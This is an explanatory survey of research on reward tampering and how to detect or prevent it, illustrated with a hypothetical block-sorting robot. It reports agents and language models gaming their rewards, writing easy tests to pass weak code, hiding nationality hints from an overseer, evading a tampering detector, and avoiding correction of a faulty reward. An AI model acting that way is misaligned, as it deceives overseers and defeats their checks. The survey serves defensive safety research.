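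Suppose ten tomato plants form a ring. An agent that keeps walking around the ring returns to each plant every ten steps, which keeps about 88 percent of the plants watered and earns about 8.8 points per step. The agent would earn 10 points per step by standing on the bucket square instead.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning programs: A2C, which adjusts a policy directly, and Rainbow, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to collect high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden score, because they altered their own observations instead of watering the plants.

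This test may seem unfair, since the reward does not distinguish the bucket from a switch that turns on a sprinkler. Leike and colleagues accept that the agents did what their designers built them to do. They chose the task to encourage methods that cope with mistakes in the reward, because real designers will also make them.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the same task in text form, without training them on it.

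| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gaps for the two GPT models suggest that they used the bucket. But all four models did badly on both measures, whose maximums Çağatan and Zhao estimate at about 55 and 15. The instructions also didn't mention the goal, so a model could have ended up on the bucket square without understanding what it did.

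Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on other tasks, including a boat race in which an agent can earn points by stepping back and forth over one marker instead of completing laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 points of observed reward but had a hidden score near zero. On the tasks where the researchers tried them, prompts to explore, a longer memory and more precise credit for each step did not solve the problem and still left the agent maximising the observed reward.

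### Two routes to a better score

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward.

In the imaginary sorting cell, the engineers want the arm to affect the score by moving the blocks, which changes the picture and, through it, the score. But the diagram may also have two unwanted routes to the score, one through the reward function and another through that function's input. The agent has a reason to use either route only if the route exists and the agent would gain from using it.

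The remedy for the first route goes back to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. A planning agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the result with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. If Rₜ is the reward function at step t and Sₜ the state of the world, an ordinary agent at step 1 compares plans by:

R₂(S₂) + R₃(S₃) + R₄(S₄) + …

An agent that uses its present function compares them by:

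R₁(S₂) + R₁(S₃) + R₁(S₄) + …

Suppose the arm evaluates a plan to edit the program so that it counts blue pixels as red, then tip all twenty blocks into the red bin. If no blocks overlap, the edited program would give 2,000 points, the same as a perfect sort. The current program would give 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. An agent that judges the plan by the current program would gain nothing from the edit.

The engineers may still need to correct the program themselves, and whether it avoids correction can depend on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by. An agent that takes into account how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its present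 function doesn't avoid the user, so it is corrected and gathers diamonds. However, this second agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

For the second agent, the result depends on two assumptions. The reward function must score only the state of the world, and it must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. The second assumption would fail if people could inspect the robot's program and cooperated only with robots that had a certain goal, because the robot could then gain by changing its program. Everitt and colleagues ran no experiments, so they give no figure for how much the method reduces performance. The method requires an agent that can predict the results of its plans, which many trained policies don't do explicitly.

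Judging the plan by the unedited program doesn't stop the arm from covering the lens. That program would give 8,000 points to the picture that the red and blue cards produce, so the arm doesn't need to edit it.

### Scoring what the agent believes

One way to deal with the second route is to base the reward on every action and observation so far, instead of only the latest picture. The reward function could then withhold points once the arm had picked up a card. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task. But their argument uses a function that rewards only that sequence, and an engineer who knew the sequence could program it directly. A practical function would have to reward many good ways to sort without rewarding bad ones.

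The other proposal, from Bill Hibbard in 2012, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world. A planning agent keeps an internal summary of what has happened so it can predict what it will observe next. When the arm covers the lens, the picture changes, but a good summary still includes the stray blue block in the red bin. If the reward depends on the summary, covering the lens does not increase the reward.

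The reward function must interpret the summary correctly, and the summary must include what matters. The second condition might not hold in the sorting cell if the agent learns its summary by predicting future pictures. If someone later tips each bin onto a tray under the camera, remembering the hidden blue block improves the agent's predictions. But if a lorry takes the bins away unopened, forgetting the block never causes a wrong prediction, so the summary may leave it out.

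Scoring beliefs also doesn't correct a badly written rule. If the rule rewards blocks that are red, an agent can paint a blue block red, correctly believe that it has done so, and collect the reward. To prevent this, the rule has to specify the color of the plastic under any paint.

Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that used belief-based rewards and judged plans by the present reward function would have no reason to use either unwanted route, as long as the assumptions held. They also point out that sharing a camera discourages some tampering. An arm that uses the scoring camera to find its blocks would blind itself by covering the lens. If the engineers give the scoring program its own camera, the arm loses that reason to keep the lens clear.

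### Feedback on an action the robot didn't take

The analysis so far concerns what a planning agent would gain. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead examines which behaviour each training update strengthens. This question also applies to policies that act from habit.

The method changes ordinary training in two ways. First, a supervisor rates how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected rating. The agent doesn't add up later rewards, because the rating already accounts for those consequences. The second change, called decoupling, is that the policy independently produces two actions at each step. The agent carries out one and the supervisor rates the other, and only that rating affects the training.

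Suppose the sorting arm can either carry a stray block, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a faulty button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. The policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action that the supervisor rates | Average rating if the arm also takes that action | Average rating if the arm's action is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the stray | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
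| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the higher rating, so it becomes more common. With decoupling, the arm presses the button half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so both ratings rise by an average of 5. Carrying is still rated higher by an average of 1, so training makes carrying more common.

This works perfectly only if tampering raises all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails if taking an action raises the ratings of that action in particular. For example, suppose covering a stray block left behind a picture that persuaded the supervisor that covering was a good idea. The more often the arm covered blocks, the higher the ratings for covering would become.

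The method also needs accurate ratings for actions whose results the supervisor never sees. The pixel formula can't provide them because it can only score actions the arm has taken.

### Apples and movable scores

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab, a simulated 3D world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel it can't tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or carry those blocks.

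The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the attempt. It is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Uesato and colleagues recorded tampering in an attempt if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
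|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled ratings, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ratings, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled ratings, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The agent with the protected channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent rate probably came from accidental contact. The better decoupled agent had the same rate.

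Switching to ratings produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. These agents gathered apples as intended, but they picked up a feedback block when their route passed next to one. They had no reason to seek out the blocks, because a rating covers only one action. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more.

The penalty for tampering failed. The detector had caught every attempt that involved tampering by a separate agent trained with ordinary reward, but an agent trained against the detector learned to tamper without setting it off in 46 percent of attempts.

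The two decoupled agents scored about 7 and 20 percent lower than the agent with the protected channel. The gap may be larger in practice, since the ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task through the protected channel. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a good supervisor despite being able to corrupt the feedback, but not where such a supervisor would come from. The agents trained on ordinary reward had no such help.

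### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the short-sighted part of this approach. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

reward now + approval now

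Suppose the red card is in a drawer. Fetching it earns no points by itself, but lets the arm cover the lens afterwards. Ordinary training gives that step some credit for the points that follow. Under MONA, fetching the card earns only the overseer's approval. The overseer can withhold approval because it sees no reason for a sorting robot to fetch the card, even if it doesn't know that the card could fool the camera.

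Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to influence the rewards for later steps. But it can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

They tested the method on a simulated task with a camera, based on an earlier toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the attempt ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that interferes with the camera can earn points for both boxes.

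With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box as intended, while agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to tamper. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job well, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it performed well without tampering. They had calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in this test already knew the right behaviour.

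The same trade-off appeared in older work on TAMER, a method in which a person rates an agent's actions and the agent chooses the action it predicts will be rated highest. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), versions that looked further ahead performed better when researchers changed the layout of a grid, but they also began to exploit their trainers, because people tend to give more praise than criticism.

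Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. With ordinary training, the models wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then wrote poor code that passed them. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but did better on a separate set of good tests.

### When short-sightedness doesn't help

MONA can't prevent a trick that earns its reward in a single step. In the sorting cell, dropping a red block on a stray blue one immediately earns 100 points more than dropping it on the bare floor. If each drop counts as one step, MONA leaves this incentive in place unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the extra 100 points. Smaller steps would help somewhat, because the arm would need approval to move towards the stray block. But if the arm were already above that block, letting go would still earn the extra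 points. The engineers could remove the pixel reward and train on approval alone.

The overseer also must not base approval on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers had designed the data so that knowing the nationality helped. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and MONA prevented this. The hints returned when the researchers instead had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based approval on the result. Approving the arm's moves by looking at the final picture of the bins would similarly bring back the incentive to change the picture.

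The drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts at the time. For this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the possible remedies for deceptive agents.

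This loss would probably be small for a sorting robot. People already know how to put a blue block in a blue bin, so there is little to gain from a strategy nobody understands. An unusual grip might be faster, but the overseer could approve the destination of each block and leave the grip to a separate controller. Uesato and colleagues likewise suggest that people rate goal locations instead of individual motor commands.

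### Who would rate the sorting robot?

A person who rates a move before the arm makes it has an advantage over the camera that scores the finished sort, because the overhead picture still shows a stray block that the arm has not yet covered. If a proposed move would release a red block at that spot, the person can see that it would hide the stray block and reject the move.

Uesato and colleagues consider a version of their method in which a person rates every proposed action before the agent takes it. They call it impractical because the agent would have to wait for each rating. Decoupling avoids the wait because the supervisor rates an action other than the one the agent takes, and can do so later. In the sorting cell, the supervisor would need the picture from before the move, stored where the arm couldn't change it.

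The number of ratings is a bigger obstacle. Most of the REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person who gave one rating per second without a break would need more than three years to rate that many steps. However, Uesato and colleagues cite other rating-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. A sorting robot would also need only one rating per block if the person rated each block's destination.

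*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes TAMER as a way for people who know little about robotics to train a robot, so learning from ratings is a familiar idea in the field. Researchers could test whether it reduces tampering on real hardware by training one arm on the pixel score and another on ratings of its proposed moves, then comparing how often each covers a stray block.

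## Can a false good reading be told from a true one?

Sometimes nobody has rated the robot's moves, and a detector has only the good readings from a finished sort. In the imaginary sorting cell, the cameras show ten red blocks in one bin and ten blue blocks in the other, and the scales show 500 g and 600 g. The arm may have sorted the blocks, or it may have covered a stray block and wedged something under the scales. Since the readings are identical either way, the detector needs other evidence, such as a record of the arm's movements.

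### A diamond, a robber and three sensors

Roger and colleagues built four datasets for testing such detectors. Each item describes a situation in text and comes with several yes-or-no readings. In the trusted items, the readings always match the truth. These items represent cases people fully understand, such as the behaviour of a robot that is still copying human demonstrations. In the untrusted items, every reading can be good even when the outcome is bad. The detector can learn from the readings in both sets, but the researchers withhold the truth about the untrusted items until scoring.

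In the main dataset, each item is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each carry out a few actions. Three sensors then test whether the vault's shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether its hardest object is as hard as one, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The detector must determine whether the diamond is still there.

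In one false positive, the robber has taken the diamond, but the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three sensors therefore report a diamond.

Roger and colleagues wrote 105 action templates. The trusted items use only the 29 easy ones, which never make all the readings good when the diamond is gone.

| Type of item | Trusted | Untrusted |
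|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, all readings good | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Diamond gone, all readings good (false positive) | 0 | 2,000 |
| All readings bad | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Some readings good, some bad | 0 | 3,000 |

The second dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and goes through the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to fake the results of all three checks instead of earning the money. GPT-4 also answered questions about each story, and its answers provided both the readings and the truth.

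In the third, a language model rewrites a passage of text to add joy, predictions and a film reference if the passage meets a certain condition, such as being technical. The readings show whether these features are present, but other instructions can produce similar features even when the passage doesn't meet the condition.

In the fourth dataset, the question is whether a program is correct, and the readings are test results. In one example, a function should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This resembles the sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list.

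### Learning to detect tampering without labelled examples

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the readings of three sensors from the text. To do this, a model may have to infer whether the diamond is still there. If it does, its activations, the numbers it computes internally, should contain that information. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, might be able to extract it.

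Training a probe on the trusted items alone may not work. In those items, "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors report a diamond" are always true together, so the probe could learn to detect either one. The researchers tried several ways to solve this problem.

The most successful method was to probe the model for evidence of tampering. If one sensor shows a diamond and another doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers train the probe to tell trusted items from untrusted items with mixed readings, then apply it to items whose readings are all good, hoping that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. In the sorting cell, the probe would be trained on bins where the arm covered a stray block but didn't fake the weight.

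Another method, dirtiness probing, compares trusted and untrusted items whose readings are all good. It relies on false positives looking stranger than true successes. A third method removes from the activations the information about whether all the readings are good, then trains a probe on the trusted items.

The last method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model to predict whether all the readings are good. It leaves out untrusted items whose readings are all good, though the model still learns to predict their individual readings. This is meant to make the model base its overall prediction on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

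The researchers evaluated each method by its AUROC, here the chance that the method gives a random true success a higher score than a random false positive. On the diamond programs, the AUROC was 0.93 for probing for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. The table compares the methods with two simple baselines, fine-tuning the model on the trusted items or on all the readings, and with a probe trained on the true answers, which serves as a ceiling.

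| Dataset | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Four methods did better | The paper's accounts conflict |
| Stories | Three probes did better | Far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for tampering did notably better | Clearly below |
| Program correctness | No method did significantly better | Far below |

Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that four did.

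Even an AUROC of 0.93 leaves many mistakes. If the scores of true successes and false positives follow bell curves of equal width, blocking 95 percent of the false positives would mean rejecting about a third of the true successes. But it would cut the share of false positives among accepted untrusted items with all-good readings from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Roger and colleagues also show that a developer could choose the cut-off without knowing the true answers. They aimed to let 5 percent of false positives through, and the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

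The methods probably failed on program correctness partly because mixed test results there usually come from ordinary bugs rather than tampering. A sorting cell would have the same problem if its scale and camera readings often differed for reasons unrelated to tampering.

The best probe failed when the researchers added a note to each story saying whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, which is absent when tampering succeeds.

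### What a sorting version would need

People wrote the tricks in the diamond programs, and GPT-4 wrote the stories from prompts that often told it to include tampering. No AI system in these experiments learned to tamper or tried to evade the detectors. The diamond test items also leave out cases where the diamond is still there but a sensor would have reported it even if it were gone, which might be harder to classify.

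The models may also have relied on patterns in the text without understanding the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before. A detector that depends on such patterns might not transfer to a robot.

Researchers would need records of an arm at work to build a version for the two-bin sorting cell. The trusted runs could come from a fixed program that carries one block at a time, with people checking the bins. The untrusted runs should come from policies trained on the readings, so that any tampering is learned. Each record would contain the starting picture and the arm's movements, which replace the Python program. A model would first learn to predict the camera and scale readings from the picture and movements.

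Some runs would have to fail partway, for example by leaving a covered stray block in the red bin and 560 g on its scale. Otherwise, there would be no mixed readings for training the most successful probe. The researchers would also need correct sorts that look odd, such as blocks heaped in one corner, to test whether the detector flags sorts just because they look unfamiliar.

They would need hand counts only to check the trusted runs and to score the detector. At one minute per run, a single arm would take two weeks of nonstop work to produce 20,000 untrusted runs. Opening the bins after 675 test runs, to match the number of test stories, would take about 22 hours at two minutes each.

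A well-trained arm may produce few mixed readings, because training penalises tampering that fails. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering. Another option is to train a copy of the policy with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings, somewhere its tampering would do little harm.

### Does tampering work by a different mechanism?

All these methods assume that tampering and success look different inside the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has investigated whether this must be true. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that a model normally predicts that sensors will agree because they all respond to the same thing in the world. If someone fakes the readings, the model may also predict agreement, but only because the fakes were designed to match. A detector might be able to find this difference in how the model reaches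 the same prediction.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a method that first finds the normal reason for good readings in cases without tampering, then checks whether that reason still applies in a new case.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, stand 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 percent of steps, so by chance B should fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 percent of steps. It does so a hundred times as often, on 0.01 percent of steps.

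Suppose scientists who see only the sensors' signals, and don't know what a glider is, train a model that predicts the signals by simulating the grid. The pattern normally occurs because five particular cells come alive and nothing gets in their way. For each new pair of signals, a program can check whether both conditions held in the simulation. If one glider set off A and a different one set off B, the signals look normal but don't have their normal cause, so the program flags the pair.

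In a correct sort, the same ten red blocks produce both the right picture and the right weight. In a faked sort, a red block covering a blue one makes the picture right, and the wedge makes the weight right.

The method may also flag true readings. For example, an unusual pattern of cells can launch a real glider in a way that the normal explanation doesn't cover. ARC suggests looking for the most recent event that caused both signals, but isn't sure that this would work. A sorting arm that found a new way to grip blocks might similarly set off false alarms, which would be tolerable if someone could check each one just by looking in a bin.

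### A number that passes for the wrong reason

ARC has also looked for cases where two mechanisms give the same result but no efficient method can determine which one produced it. The closest case it found involves prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. It multiplies n copies of a smaller number a together and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. The remainder is usually different if n is not prime, but it can still be a.

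| n | a | Remainder | Passes? | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 341 = 11 × 31 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 341 = 11 × 31 | 3 | 168 | No | No |
| 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 | Any | a | Yes | No |

Trying a second value of a shows that 341 is not prime, but 561 passes with every value. It is one of the rare non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, that do this. It passes because of a coincidence in its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 exactly. A prime gives the same test result for a different reason, which is that it cannot be split into smaller factors.

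Suppose an AI system can recognise primes only by using the Fermat test. If it is asked for a prime greater than 3 that is divisible by 3, it should answer that there isn't one. But if it searches upwards for such a number that always passes the test, it will return the composite number 561. Likewise, if the real task is hard enough, an AI system that searches for actions with good predicted readings may find tampering, even when nothing in its predictions distinguishes tampering from success.

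Mathematicians can tell 561 from a prime. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67 × 67 = 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 is not prime. Better tests look for numbers like 67. The example is therefore a hard case, not a proven counterexample, and ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that couldn't be told apart efficiently.

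ARC worries that training might find the Fermat test without finding a better one. For many years, until the 1970s, people knew the Fermat test but no better one. The post's author guessed at about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. The claim covers every possible model, so a detector could still work on many real ones even if the claim is false.

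One reader of the ARC post objected that its prime-number example shows a lack of ability, which more training data could fix. The post's author replied that a system doesn't need to understand a trick to find it, because it can try many actions until one is predicted to look good. But the author also called the example "extremely unlike sensor tampering".

The example seems a poor match for a sorting cell with good instruments. To predict the weight of each bin and the view from below, a model would probably have to encode the blue block's position, which a probe could test for. If the model only had to predict the overhead picture, it could do so without encoding the hidden block's position, and the probe would then have nothing to detect.

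If different mechanisms can't always be told apart, one of ARC's fallback plans is to make tampering harder than doing the task. Engineers might do the same in the sorting cell.

### Are newer detectors better?

The research group EleutherAI has tested simpler detectors on language models. It trained models to answer questions correctly if the prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule if it began with "Bob". A detector had to spot the Bob cases without labelled examples of them. The early results looked strong, with an average AUROC of 0.95.

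However, all the normal prompts contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They used 16 names for each type of behaviour, trained the detectors on easy questions, and tested them on hard questions with new names. Scores fell on many of the tasks, sometimes by a lot. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks.

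| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors scored 1.00 on addition and multiplication with both models, but no detector worked well on every task. The city questions were an unusually severe test because, for normal prompts, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy questions and never in the hard ones. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than guessing, which is harder to excuse because both models had learned the two kinds of behaviour.

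Detection was worse overall on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Johnston and colleagues say more experiments would be needed to find out whether more capable models are generally harder to check. If they are, a detector that works on today's robots might fail on later ones.

Most of these detectors measure how unusual a model's activations are and don't examine why it gave its answer. EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's idea, which estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently did better than methods that use only activations. But the methods closer to ARC's idea don't search for the normal reason behind an answer, so their results are weak evidence about whether ARC's full proposal would work.

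In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of training data that doesn't show which of two rules is intended. They propose learning a set of concepts instead of choosing one. For the sorting cell, the set might include "red when seen from above" and "made of the red plastic". These two concepts agree on every trusted bin, so a bin where they disagree would be worth opening.

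Johnston and colleagues think that detectors like theirs may help where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests. Choosing which bins to inspect is a low-stakes use. Suppose 1,000 bins have perfect readings, 200 of them are false positives, and an inspector has time to open 50. Opening 50 at random would find about 10 false positives. Opening the 50 that a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 ranked most suspicious would find about 48, given the bell curves assumed earlier. Nobody knows yet whether a detector could score that well on a real sorting arm.

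The detector would probably become less reliable if its output became part of the arm's reward, because the arm could learn to evade it, as an agent did in Uesato and colleagues' apple-gathering experiment. The engineers could use the detector only to choose bins for inspection, but if they then penalised the arm for what they found, training would still favour tricks that the detector misses. Opening some bins at random as well would show how many cases the detector was missing.
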